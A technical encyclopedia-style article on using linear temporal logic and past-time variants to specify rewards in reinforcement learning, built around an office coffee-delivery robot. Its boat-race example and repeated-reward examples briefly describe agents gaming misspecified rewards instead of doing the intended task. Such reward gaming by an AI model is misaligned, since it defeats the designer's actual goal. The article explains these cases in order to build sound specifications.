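# Linear temporal logic and its finite-trace variants as objectives for reinforcement learning

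## Agents, rewards and records of behaviour

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time, such as "the robot eventually reaches the office" or "the robot never enters a hazard". Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Combining the two lets a designer write the wanted behaviour as a formula and leave the agent to learn how to make it true. Researchers in automated planning, where the agent already knows how its environment works, attached rewards to temporal formulas as early as 1996. Variants of the logic have multiplied since then, partly because LTL describes runs that go on forever, while many tasks end.

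Designers use formulas because numerical rewards are awkward to write by hand. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, give the example of a simulated boat race in which the agent gets 3 points whenever the boat enters a marked tile in the direction of the tile's arrow. The agent learns to shuttle back and forth over a single tile without ever going round the course. A formula only has to state the task, but a reward function must also guide the learner towards it, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), identify as part of the difficulty.

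### The Markov decision process

Most of this work models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. At every step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. A policy gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state.

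"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their 2018 textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this as a requirement on the state more than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In one of their examples, a robot that collects empty cans in an office has just two states, battery high and battery low. If it searches for cans on a low battery, it may run flat and need rescuing, which gives a reward of −3. How the battery came to be low doesn't affect the reward, so the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action (and, in some definitions, the next state).

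Some tasks break naturally into episodes, runs that finish in a terminal state and then start afresh. Others go on without limit. To cover both, Sutton and Barto define the return, the quantity that the agent tries to maximise on average, as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of one step cuts the value of a reward of 1 to 0.9, and a delay of ten steps cuts it to about 0.35. Discounting keeps endless sums finite (a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10). It also puts a price on delay, which is sometimes what the designer wants. The same chapter has an exercise about a robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and that shows no sign of improving. Every escape scores 1 however long it takes, so the robot has no reason to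 hurry.

### Labels and traces

A state usually holds much more detail than a goal requires. The designer therefore picks a few atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current step, and a labelling function that returns the set of propositions true at that step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the propositions as high-level events that the agent can detect, and illustrates them with a small office grid that later papers have often reused.

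Take a robot in such an office, with four propositions:

- c: the robot picks up coffee
- o: the robot is at the office
- h: the robot is in a hazard
- b: the robot is at the charger

The proposition c is true only at the step where the robot picks up the coffee, not while it carries the cup down the corridor.

A run of the robot leaves behind a trace, the sequence of its labels. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a run on a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. The robot starts in cell (4,6), with the coffee machine one cell to its left and the office two cells below it. It moves left, right, down and down. In the letters used here, the trace is

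$$\{\},\ \{c\},\ \{\},\ \{\},\ \{o\}.$$

The trace has five labels for four moves because the starting cell has a label too. If the robot had started at its charger, the first label would have been {b}, and if the floor in the office doorway had been wet, the last would have been {o, h}. This trace is finite, but a robot that never stops produces an infinite one.

A temporal formula is evaluated on a trace of labels, so it cannot reflect anything the labels omit, and wrong labels cause serious problems. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives a version of the coffee errand in which the agent is mistaken about which cells hold the coffee and the office. No finite-state machine that reads those mistaken labels can reproduce the rewards the agent receives. Parac and colleagues note that real sensors are noisy and that most earlier methods assumed perfect labels. *Reinforcement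 Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) claims that without a suitable labelling function, a reward machine (a finite-state machine that outputs rewards) cannot express even a Markovian task. This is true of machines whose rewards depend only on labels, but not of the general definition in Toro Icarte and colleagues, where each machine state supplies a reward function over the environment's own states.

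### Coffee first, then the office

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then going to the office. The robot does this in the run above. In another run, it starts in the same cell and moves down, down, up and down. The trace is {}, {}, {o}, {}, {o}, and the robot never reaches the coffee machine.

Both runs end with the same move, down from cell (4,5) into cell (4,4). A Markovian reward on grid positions must therefore be the same for that move in both runs. If the reward is 1, the robot has no reason to fetch the coffee, since the office is only two steps away. If it is 0, the correct run gets no reward for its delivery. Adding a separate reward for each visit to the coffee machine could lead the robot to step on and off the coffee cell repeatedly to collect more reward, the same problem as in the boat race.

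The reward for this task is non-Markovian: it depends on the history of states. (*DeepDFA* (2026) points out that history can also enter through the transitions, so that the environment itself responds to the distant past. Here only the reward has a memory.)

One bit of memory fixes this problem. The robot records whether c has been true yet, and receives a reward of 1 when it enters the office with the bit switched on. The reward now depends only on the current cell and bit. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the grid position alone was an inadequate state for this task because it left out the part of the past that still matters, which the bit supplies.

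*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) applies the same fix to a process with two states, one where a goal is true and one where it is false, and a reward for the first time the goal becomes true. Adding a bit that records whether the goal has been true before gives four states, exactly one of which carries the reward. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017), a robot should bring coffee only after someone has asked for it, and the bit records the request.

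Markovian rewards also fail to capture some tasks that don't require steps in a particular order. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the reward hypothesis, the view that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal, and proved that no Markovian reward function can express certain tasks. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes action 2 in both. Any reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal makes the unacceptable one optimal as well. Roughly, if switching to action 2 in either state alone does not reduce the expected return, switching in both does not reduce it either. If the acceptable policies only need to beat the unacceptable one and may differ in value among themselves, giving action 2 a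 lower reward in both states solves the example.

Abel and colleagues doubt that a reward that depends on the entire history is a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A robot with four possible moves at each step has over a million different ten-step sequences. The coffee errand needs a memory that stays small however long the run gets.

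### A machine with three states

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a memory of this kind. It has a finite set of states, including one starting state and some accepting states, and a transition function that maps the current state and the next label to exactly one new state. The DFA reads a finite trace label by label and accepts it if the last state it reaches is accepting.

The automaton for the coffee errand can be drawn as three circles in a row. The left circle, $q_0$, means "no coffee yet". It has a loop for every label without c and an arrow to the middle circle for {c}. The middle circle, $q_1$, means "coffee picked up, office still to come". It has a loop for every label without o and an arrow to the right circle for every label with o. The right circle, $q_2$, means "done". It is the only accepting state, and it loops on every label because nothing the robot does later can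 undo the delivery. The transition function must cover every possible label, so there is also an arrow from $q_0$ straight to $q_2$ for {c, o}. That label never occurs in this office because the coffee machine and the office are different cells.

Here are the two runs again, with the DFA's state after it has read each label.

| Step | Correct run: cell | Label | DFA | Wrong run: cell | Label | DFA |
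|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4,6) | {} | $q_0$ | (4,6) | {} | $q_0$ |
| 1 | (3,6) | {c} | $q_1$ | (4,5) | {} | $q_0$ |
| 2 | (4,6) | {} | $q_1$ | (4,4) | {o} | $q_0$ |
| 3 | (4,5) | {} | $q_1$ | (4,5) | {} | $q_0$ |
| 4 | (4,4) | {o} | $q_2$ | (4,4) | {o} | $q_0$ |

Pairing the environment's state with the DFA's state gives a larger MDP with states such as "cell (4,5), $q_1$". The reward is Markovian again in this MDP. It is 1 for a step on which the DFA enters $q_2$ and 0 for every other step.

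The environment state in each pair changes with the same probabilities as before, and the DFA state changes according to the labels. Brafman and colleagues prove that the enlarged process assigns the same rewards along every run as the original, so an ordinary MDP algorithm can solve it, and the solution also applies to the original. The drawback is a larger state space. The grid's 108 cells become 324 pairs, and longer tasks need bigger automata.

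The pairing helps the policy as well as the reward. In cell (4,6), the best move is left if the robot does not have coffee yet and down if it does. A policy based only on the cell cannot make that distinction.

Adding "and never enter a hazard" to the errand requires a fourth state, which the machine enters from $q_0$ or $q_1$ on reading h and never leaves. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similar machine for their office environment, where the hazards are decorations that break if the agent steps on them. A breakage ends the episode without reward. They also note that a machine with finitely many states cannot count without bound, so it cannot make the reward depend on exactly how many times the robot has visited a cell.

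### What the agent should maximise

A designer who has a task and a machine that tracks it must still choose the quantity the agent should maximise. The usual choice in reinforcement learning is the expected return. Another is the satisfaction probability, the probability that a run under the policy makes the formula true. A policy that maximises one may not maximise the other, as Jothimurugan and colleagues show with a small MDP.

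In an office version of this example, a robot can take a short corridor, which brings it to the office in one step with probability one half and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. Or it can spend one step getting to a lift, which then delivers it with probability $\varepsilon$ on each further step. Once at the office, it stays there and earns a reward of 1 per step. The formula "eventually at the office" holds with probability one half if the robot takes the corridor and with probability 1 if it takes the lift, because the lift has the same positive chance of arriving at every step.

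The expected returns are

$$\text{corridor: } \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)} \qquad \text{lift: } \frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expected return is 4.5 for the corridor and about 0.74 for the lift, so an agent that maximises return risks the corridor. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the lift's return rises to about 7.4 and the agent chooses it instead. The two options break even at $\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.11 here. A designer who knew that $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 could make the agent choose the lift by raising $\gamma$ above roughly 0.99, but in reinforcement learning the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities in advance.

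The conflict disappears if all runs have the same fixed length. When the agent receives a reward after the last step, 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

Satisfaction probability treats each run as either a success or a failure, so a robot that narrowly misses a hazard does as well as one that stays far from it. Some researchers therefore use a graded score for how well a run satisfies the formula. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) gives formulas on finite traces a value between 0 and 1 in place of true or false. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued measurements such as distance or speed, has a robustness score, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula by some margin and negative when the run violates it. For "always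 stay at least one metre from the hazard", the score is the smallest distance during the run minus one metre. For two requirements joined by "and", it is the lower of their two scores.

Averaging such a score over runs can favour a risky policy, as in the corridor gamble. Suppose one policy always passes the hazard at 1.1 metres, scoring 0.1 on every run. Another stays 6 metres away in 30% of runs, scoring 5, and drives into the hazard in the other 70%, scoring −1. The second policy has the higher average, 0.8, although it breaks the rule in most runs. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, have their agents maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and use expected robustness only as an extra evaluation measure.

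## 1977 to 1990: linear temporal logic and the kinds of property it can state

In the 1970s, most work on proving programs correct concerned programs that take an input and halt. Such a program is correct if it halts with the right output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that this approach ignored operating systems, which do not normally halt and have no final output to check. He proposed that an operating system is correct if it eventually grants every request.

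One way to state that every request is eventually granted is to use explicit time variables: for every time $t_1$ at which a request arrives, there is a time $t_2 \ge t_1$ at which the system grants it. Pnueli thought such variables were more powerful than the proofs needed and obscured which facts about time a proof relied on. He instead borrowed two operators from tense logic, G for "always, from now on" and F for "now or at some later time". The condition then becomes G(request → F grant).

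The 1977 logic had only two temporal operators, F and G. By 1980 it also had X ("next") and U ("until"), which are enough to define all the others.

### Formulas on an infinite trace

LTL formulas follow the grammar

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \land \varphi \mid X\varphi \mid \varphi\ U\ \varphi$$

where p is any atomic proposition. "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are abbreviations, as in ordinary logic. A formula is true or false at each step of an infinite trace $\sigma = \sigma_0, \sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, where $\sigma_i$ is the label at step $i$. With $\sigma, i \models \varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true at step $i$ of $\sigma$", the conditions are:

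- $\sigma, i \models p$ if $p \in \sigma_i$
- $\sigma, i \models X\varphi$ if $\sigma, i+1 \models \varphi$
- $\sigma, i \models \varphi\ U\ \psi$ if there is a step $j \ge i$ with $\sigma, j \models \psi$, and $\sigma, k \models \varphi$ for every $k$ with $i \le k < j$

"Not" and "and" have their usual meanings. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The other operators are shorthand:

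$$F\varphi = \text{true}\ U\ \varphi \qquad G\varphi = \neg F \neg\varphi$$
$$\varphi\ R\ \psi = \neg(\neg\varphi\ U\ \neg\psi) \qquad \varphi\ W\ \psi = (\varphi\ U\ \psi) \lor G\varphi$$

W, or weak until, drops the requirement that $\psi$ ever comes true. The formula ¬o W c forbids the robot from visiting the office before it has picked up coffee, and a robot that does neither satisfies it. R, or release, requires $\psi$ to hold up to and including the first step at which $\varphi$ holds, or forever if there is no such step. So c R ¬o differs from ¬o W c only when the first coffee and the first office visit fall on the same step, which only ¬o W c allows.

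Notation varies between papers. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) uses U for weak until, and *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) uses V for release.

Suppose the robot from the previous section fetches coffee, delivers it, crosses an empty cell and then parks at its charger forever. The table evaluates three formulas on this trace: ¬o U c (the robot gets coffee and does not visit the office before then), F(c ∧ F o) (the robot gets coffee and then visits the office) and G(o → X b) (whenever the robot is at the office, it is at the charger on the next step).

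| Step | Label | ¬o U c | F o | F(c ∧ F o) | o → X b | G(o → X b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | true | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | {c} | true | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | {} | false | true | false | true | false |
| 3 | {} | false | true | false | true | false |
| 4 | {o} | false | true | false | false | false |
| 5 | {} | false | false | false | true | true |
| 6 onwards | {b} | false | false | false | true | true |

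The trace satisfies the first two formulas. It violates the third because the robot takes two steps to get from the office to the charger. From step 2 onwards, ¬o U c is false because the robot doesn't get coffee again, but only the row for step 0 determines whether the trace satisfies a formula.

In verification, a program satisfies a formula only if every possible run satisfies it. This is stricter than requiring a satisfaction probability of 1. On the lift route in the previous section, there is one possible run in which the agent waits in the lift for ever, so that run does not satisfy F o. A verifier would therefore reject the lift route, even though that run has probability zero.

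### Four conditions on prefixes

A property, in this literature, is a set of infinite traces. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, built a classification of properties out of conditions on finite prefixes, such as "the last label contains b". They obtained four basic classes by varying how many prefixes of the trace must meet the condition:

- Safety: all of them. G ¬h keeps the robot out of hazards for ever.
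- Guarantee: at least one. F o sends it to the office at some point.
- Recurrence: infinitely many. G F b makes it return to the charger again and again.
- Persistence: all but finitely many. F G b makes it settle at the charger for good.

The condition can concern the whole prefix as well as its last label. The coffee errand F(c ∧ F o) is a guarantee property because it holds as soon as some prefix ends at the office and contains a coffee. The rule ¬o W c is a safety property because it requires every prefix that ends at the office to contain a coffee. Manna and Pnueli write such conditions with past operators such as O ("once"), so the errand becomes F(o ∧ O c) and the rule becomes G(o → O c). Several recent logics use finite-trace formulas to state the condition on the prefix instead.

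Negation turns a safety property into a guarantee property and vice versa. For example, the negation of G ¬h is F h. Recurrence and persistence are paired in the same way. Every safety or guarantee property is also both a recurrence property and a persistence property. F o, for instance, is a recurrence property because a trace with one office visit has infinitely many prefixes that contain an office visit.

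Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the class that Manna and Pnueli call obligation. One example is G ¬h ∧ F o, "reach the office and never enter a hazard". Another is F h → F b, which says that if the robot ever enters a hazard, it must visit its charger at some point in the run. Combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the largest class, reactivity. For example, G F c → G F o says that if the robot picks up coffee infinitely often, it must visit the office infinitely often. Every LTL formula is equivalent to a conjunction of formulas of this form, provided that the conditions in place of c and o can use operators that look backward in time.

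Pnueli's request-and-grant condition is a recurrence property in the hierarchy. For the robot, the condition is G(c → F o), "every coffee pick-up leads to an office visit", which is equivalent to requiring that at infinitely many steps no coffee is awaiting delivery. Manna and Pnueli call formulas of this shape response formulas. The outer G is needed because c → F o alone applies only to coffee picked up at step 0.

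A response formula allows many different behaviours. One visit to the office answers every earlier pick-up, so the robot could collect nine coffees and make one trip. It could also satisfy the formula trivially by never touching the coffee machine. Manna and Pnueli warn about a similar gap in specifications for programs that share a resource. If the only rule is that two programs must never use the resource at the same time, a system that never lets either of them use it satisfies the specification. Similarly, a robot whose only instruction is G ¬h can stay at its charger. Manna and Pnueli suggest using the classes as a checklist, so that after writing the safety requirements, the designer asks whether something also has to happen, and whether it has to happen once or for ever.

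### Safety and liveness

An older division, which Leslie Lamport proposed in 1977, has only two parts. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines a liveness property as one for which every finite sequence of labels has some infinite continuation that satisfies the property. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it.

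Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one usually finds a quantity that keeps shrinking until the good thing happens, such as the robot's remaining distance to the office.

A liveness property is one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy. F o qualifies, because any finite trace can continue with a visit to the office. In everyday use, "liveness" often just means a goal to reach, with F o as the standard example, but this does not match the formal definition. The formula ¬h U o, "reach the office without entering a hazard first", also describes a goal to reach, yet it is not a liveness property, because no continuation can satisfy it once the agent has entered a hazard on the way. G F b is a liveness property, even though no single visit to the charger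 fulfils it. The everyday usage also hides a difference that matters a great deal to a learning agent, which is that one event is enough to satisfy F o but not G F b. Manna and Pnueli call properties like F o "guarantee" properties.

The definition of liveness ignores what the environment allows. A robot stuck in the corridor of the previous section will never reach the office, but F o is still a liveness property because the definition covers all sequences of labels, including those the robot cannot produce. The definition also depends on runs being infinite, because on a run that ends, F o can fail permanently at the last step.

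Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, ¬h U o is the intersection of ¬h W o and F o. In general, the safety part can be the set of traces whose every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy the original property. The liveness part can then be the original property plus every trace outside the safety part, so only the traces in the original property belong to both.

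They also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, which shows how weak the formal definition of liveness is. Even the safety property G ¬h is the intersection of G ¬h ∨ F G b and G ¬h ∨ F G ¬b. After any finite run, the agent can satisfy the first formula by parking at the charger forever, or the second by staying away from it forever. No run can do both, so a trace that satisfies both formulas must satisfy G ¬h.

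### What a finite prefix can settle

At any point, an agent has seen only a finite prefix of its run. Kupferman and Vardi call a prefix bad for a formula if no continuation satisfies the formula, and good if every continuation does. Either kind is enough to determine whether the whole run satisfies the formula.

| Formula | Class | Confirmed by | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬h | safety | nothing | the first h |
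| F o | guarantee | the first o | nothing |
| ¬h U o | guarantee | o with no earlier h | h before any o |
| G ¬h ∧ F o | obligation | nothing | the first h |
| G(c → F o) | recurrence | nothing | nothing |
| G F b | recurrence | nothing | nothing |
| F G b | persistence | nothing | nothing |

For the last three formulas, a finite prefix gives no evidence that the full run will satisfy or violate the formula. A robot may never return to its charger after a million visits, or may start visiting it tomorrow after never having been there. Havelund and Peled's *On monitoring linear temporal properties* classifies all LTL properties by whether an observer of a run can reach a positive verdict, a negative verdict or neither in finite time.

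A formula in the upper rows can also stay undecided at every prefix of a particular trace. If the robot wanders forever without reaching the office, F o is false, but no prefix proves it false. If every trace has a prefix that settles a formula, as with X o, the formula concerns only a bounded number of steps.

Some bad prefixes are hard to recognise. A single h violates G(¬h ∨ (X b ∧ X ¬b)), because after entering a hazard the robot would have to be both at the charger and away from it at the next step. Detecting the violation at h requires reasoning about what the formula demands next. Kupferman and Vardi show that a machine that detects every bad prefix of a safety formula can need a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. For safety formulas that people would naturally write, a much smaller machine is enough to detect every violating trace, though it may do so after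 the earliest bad prefix.

### Co-safe formulas

A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. Manna and Pnueli call this the guarantee class. It suits agents whose tasks end, because every successful run succeeds at a definite step.

A simple test recognises many co-safe formulas by their shape. The first step is to push every negation inwards until it stands directly before an atomic proposition, using rules such as

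$$\neg X\varphi = X\neg\varphi \qquad \neg G\varphi = F\neg\varphi \qquad \neg(\varphi\ R\ \psi) = \neg\varphi\ U\ \neg\psi.$$

If X, F and U are the only temporal operators in a formula after its negations have been moved inward to the atomic propositions, the formula is co-safe. F(c ∧ F o) and ¬h U o already meet this condition. ¬G b meets it once rewritten as F ¬b, but ¬F h becomes G ¬h, which does not. The negations have to be moved first because ¬F h is a safety formula even though its only temporal operator is F.

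A formula can fail the test and still be co-safe. F b ∨ G ¬b fails because it contains a G, but it is true on every trace, so even the empty prefix is good. However, every co-safe property that LTL can express has a formula that passes, so a designer who wants such a property can use only formulas that pass. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, give a new proof of this result and trace it to work from 1992. They found that some researchers still presented the question as open in 2021. The corresponding result holds for safety, with R and G in place of U and F.

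### What LTL cannot express

In a 1968 thesis, Hans Kamp proved that temporal logic with "until" can express exactly what first-order logic can express about points in time and their order. Logicians called such a logic expressively complete, but Wolper thought the term badly chosen because the logic cannot express some very simple properties.

One of them is "the robot is at the charger at every even step", with nothing required at odd steps. The formula b ∧ G(b → X ¬b) ∧ G(¬b → X b) is too strong because it forces strict alternation, so it rejects a robot that always stays at the charger. The formula b ∧ G(b → X X b) is also too strong, because a robot that happens to be at the charger at step 1 would then have to be there at every odd step.

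Wolper proved that no LTL formula can state the rule that a robot must be at its charger at every even-numbered step. If the robot is at its charger at every step except step $i$, a formula with $n$ X operators has the same truth value for every $i$ greater than $n$. A formula with nine X operators, for example, has the same truth value whether the robot is away only at step 10 or only at step 11, but only the first breaks the rule. Adding more X operators moves the problem to later steps. The same argument also applies to "at every third step" and every other fixed interval above one.

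LTL can count up to a fixed number. For example, F(c ∧ X F c) requires at least two coffees. It cannot count in cycles, so it cannot express "an even number of coffees before the first office visit". A finite-state machine can do this by switching between two states at each coffee. Cimatti and colleagues cite the result that LTL has the same expressive power as counter-free automata, roughly those that never count by cycling through several states as the same input repeats. To remedy this, Wolper added operators defined by grammars, which can express any regular pattern.

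Büchi automata are machines that accept infinite traces. They read labels as the DFA for the coffee errand does, but an infinite trace has no last state to inspect. A Büchi automaton instead accepts a trace if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for G F b. The automaton enters the accepting state whenever it reads b and the other state whenever it doesn't. Alpern and Schneider (1987) note that temporal formulas can be translated into Büchi automata mechanically, and that the automata can express more than most temporal logics. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. The automaton may also have to be nondeterministic, with several possible next states for the same label. By Manna and Pnueli's classification, deterministic Büchi automata capture exactly the recurrence properties that automata can express, so they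 cannot express F G b. A nondeterministic automaton handles F G b by guessing when the robot has settled at its charger and then checking that the robot never leaves.

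## 1996 to 1997: rewards attached to formulas about the past

A formula about the future, such as F o, may still be undecided when the agent is due a reward. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) attached rewards to formulas that describe only the past. Each of these is either true or false at every step, and later events cannot change its value at that step.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove worked on decision-theoretic planning, where a planner computes a policy from known transition probabilities. Their main result was an algorithm that automatically adds the necessary history to the states of an MDP, which they thought was difficult to do by hand.

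### Operators that look backward

They called their logic PLTL. Most recent papers call it pure-past LTL (PPLTL), and researchers returned to it from 2020 onwards, partly because its formulas translate into fairly small automata. It has two basic temporal operators, Y ("previously") and S ("since"), with these truth conditions at step $i$ of a trace $\sigma$:

- $\sigma, i \models Y\varphi$ if $i > 0$ and $\sigma, i-1 \models \varphi$
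- $\sigma, i \models \varphi\ S\ \psi$ if there is a step $j \le i$ with $\sigma, j \models \psi$, and $\sigma, k \models \varphi$ for every $k$ with $j < k \le i$

The operators O ("once") and H ("always so far") are shorthand:

$$O\varphi = \text{true}\ S\ \varphi \qquad H\varphi = \neg O \neg\varphi$$

For the office robot, ¬o S c is true if the robot has picked up coffee and has not been at the office since. H ¬h is true until the robot first enters a hazard, and false from then on.

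Every formula that begins with Y is false at step 0, because there is no earlier step. As a result, ¬Yφ is true at step 0 and Y¬φ is false, whereas ¬Xφ and X¬φ are always equivalent on an infinite trace. "The robot picks up coffee for the first time" can naturally be written as either c ∧ ¬Y O c or c ∧ Y H ¬c, but if the robot picks up coffee at step 0, only the first formula is true.

### Pairs of a formula and a number

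A decision process with non-Markovian rewards has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an MDP. The difference is that its reward function takes the whole sequence of states up to the current step. A policy can depend on the whole sequence too, and the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_i).$$

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) still uses the 1996 paper's model, with a reward function that can also depend on past actions.

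Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove specify the reward function as a short list of pairs, each with a past formula and a number. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true at that step. With the pairs (o : 2) and (h : −5), a step labelled {o, h} gives a reward of −3.

Thiébaux and colleagues repeat a list of useful behaviours from the 1996 paper. The table below adapts several of them to the robot, with a coffee pick-up in place of a request and the office as the goal. In this run, the robot starts at the office, picks up coffee at step 3 and is back at the office at steps 6 and 7. It picks up a second coffee at step 10 and returns to the office at step 13, when the run ends.

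| Rewarded behaviour | Formula | Steps with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| being at the office | o | 0, 6, 7, 13 |
| being at the office at any time after the first coffee | o ∧ O c | 6, 7, 13 |
| reaching the office right after picking up coffee | o ∧ Y c | none |
| being at the office within three steps of picking up coffee | o ∧ (Y c ∨ Y Y c ∨ Y Y Y c) | 6, 13 |
| the first office step after a coffee | o ∧ Y(¬o S c) | 6, 13 |
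| having picked up coffee | O c | 3 and every later step |
| picking up coffee for the first time | c ∧ ¬Y O c | 3 |

The first formula gives a Markovian reward because it has no temporal operator. The third never gives one in this office, where the coffee machine is three moves away.

The formula with a deadline gives the same rewards here as "the first office step after a coffee", but only because the deadline is short. With a limit of five steps, the robot would also get a reward at step 7, for waiting in the office after delivering the coffee. A designer who wants both a deadline and a single reward can join the two formulas with "and".

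Another entry in the 1996 list rewards an event at most once every k steps, by requiring that it did not happen at any of the previous k steps. For visits to the charger and k = 3, the formula is b ∧ Y¬b ∧ Y Y¬b ∧ Y Y Y¬b. It is always false at steps 0, 1 and 2, because at least one of the Y formulas refers to a step before the run began. Replacing Y¬b with ¬Y b, Y Y¬b with ¬Y Y b, and so on fixes this. Under either version, a robot that parks at its charger for good receives at most one reward for doing so, because at every later step it was also at the charger one step earlier.

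Like LTL, past formulas cannot count in cycles. For example, Thiébaux and colleagues note that no past formula can describe a reward for runs with an even number of steps, all at the charger.

### One coffee, many rewards

A designer who wants the robot to fetch coffee might well choose O c, "the robot has picked up coffee". The formula becomes true at the first coffee and then stays true, so the robot receives the reward again at every later step. If the number is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and c is first true at step 3, the total is

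$$0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^5 + \dots = 0.729 + 0.6561 + 0.59049 + \dots = \frac{0.729}{1 - 0.9} = 7.29.$$

With c ∧ ¬Y O c, the robot receives the reward once and the total is 0.729.

If there are no other rewards and runs never end, the choice does not change the optimal policy, because every policy's expected return is ten times higher with O c.

The factor of ten matters when the list has other pairs. Suppose the robot has to cross a hazard at step 2 to reach the coffee machine at step 3, and the list includes (h : −2). Crossing reduces the discounted return by 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. With a single reward for coffee, the return from the trip is 0.729 − 1.62 = −0.891, so the robot does better to stay where it is. With O c, the return is 7.29 − 1.62 = 5.67, so the robot does better to cross.

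Repeated rewards can also keep a robot from finishing its task. Suppose the list is (O c : 1) and (o ∧ O c : 5), and the episode ends when the robot delivers the coffee. Counting from the step when it picks up the coffee, a robot that goes straight to the office receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 from the first pair and 5 × 0.729 from the second, for a total of about 7.08. A robot that picks up the coffee but never delivers it receives 10.

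Repeated rewards suit goals of keeping something true. The pair (H ¬h : 1) gives the robot a reward of 1 at every step until it enters a hazard, and nothing from then on.

### Temporal variables

Both the 1996 method and its successor turn a process with non-Markovian rewards into an equivalent MDP by adding a record of the past to each state, as the DFA did for the coffee errand.

*Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) starts from a process described by Boolean variables. Seven such variables, for instance, can encode a robot's position on a grid of 108 cells. For each action and each variable, a decision tree gives the probability that the variable will be true at the next step, and another tree gives the reward. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ states, but planning algorithms designed for such trees don't have to list them.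 The translation only adds temporal variables, which record the relevant history.

For example, a robot with the pairs (c ∧ ¬Y O c : 1) and (o ∧ Y(¬o S c) : 5) receives a reward of 1 for the first coffee and 5 for every delivery. The translation has four steps.

1. Collect the temporal subformulas, meaning the parts whose outermost operator is temporal. Here they are O c, Y O c, ¬o S c and Y(¬o S c).
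2. Put Y in front of each one that does not already begin with Y, and drop duplicates. This leaves Y O c and Y(¬o S c), which become the Boolean variables $t_1$ and $t_2$.
3. Find a rule for updating each variable. The formula p S q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p S q was true at the previous step. In symbols, p S q = q ∨ (p ∧ Y(p S q)). Similarly, O p = p ∨ Y O p. At the next step, $t_1$ will therefore be true if c ∨ $t_1$ is true now, and $t_2$ will be true if c ∨ (¬o ∧ $t_2$) is true now.
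4. Rewrite the reward formulas with the new variables. The robot receives 1 when c ∧ ¬$t_1$ is true and 5 when o ∧ $t_2$ is true.

The second step is necessary because the trees calculate the next value of each variable from the current values of the others. Whether O c is true at the next step depends on whether the robot picks up coffee at that step, which the current values don't determine. The next value of Y O c depends only on the current step and earlier ones.

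Both variables are false at step 0. On the run from the earlier table, they take these values:

| Step | Label | $t_1$ (Y O c) | $t_2$ (Y(¬o S c)) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {o} | false | false | 0 |
| 1, 2 | {} | false | false | 0 |
| 3 | {c} | false | false | 1 |
| 4, 5 | {} | true | true | 0 |
| 6 | {o} | true | true | 5 |
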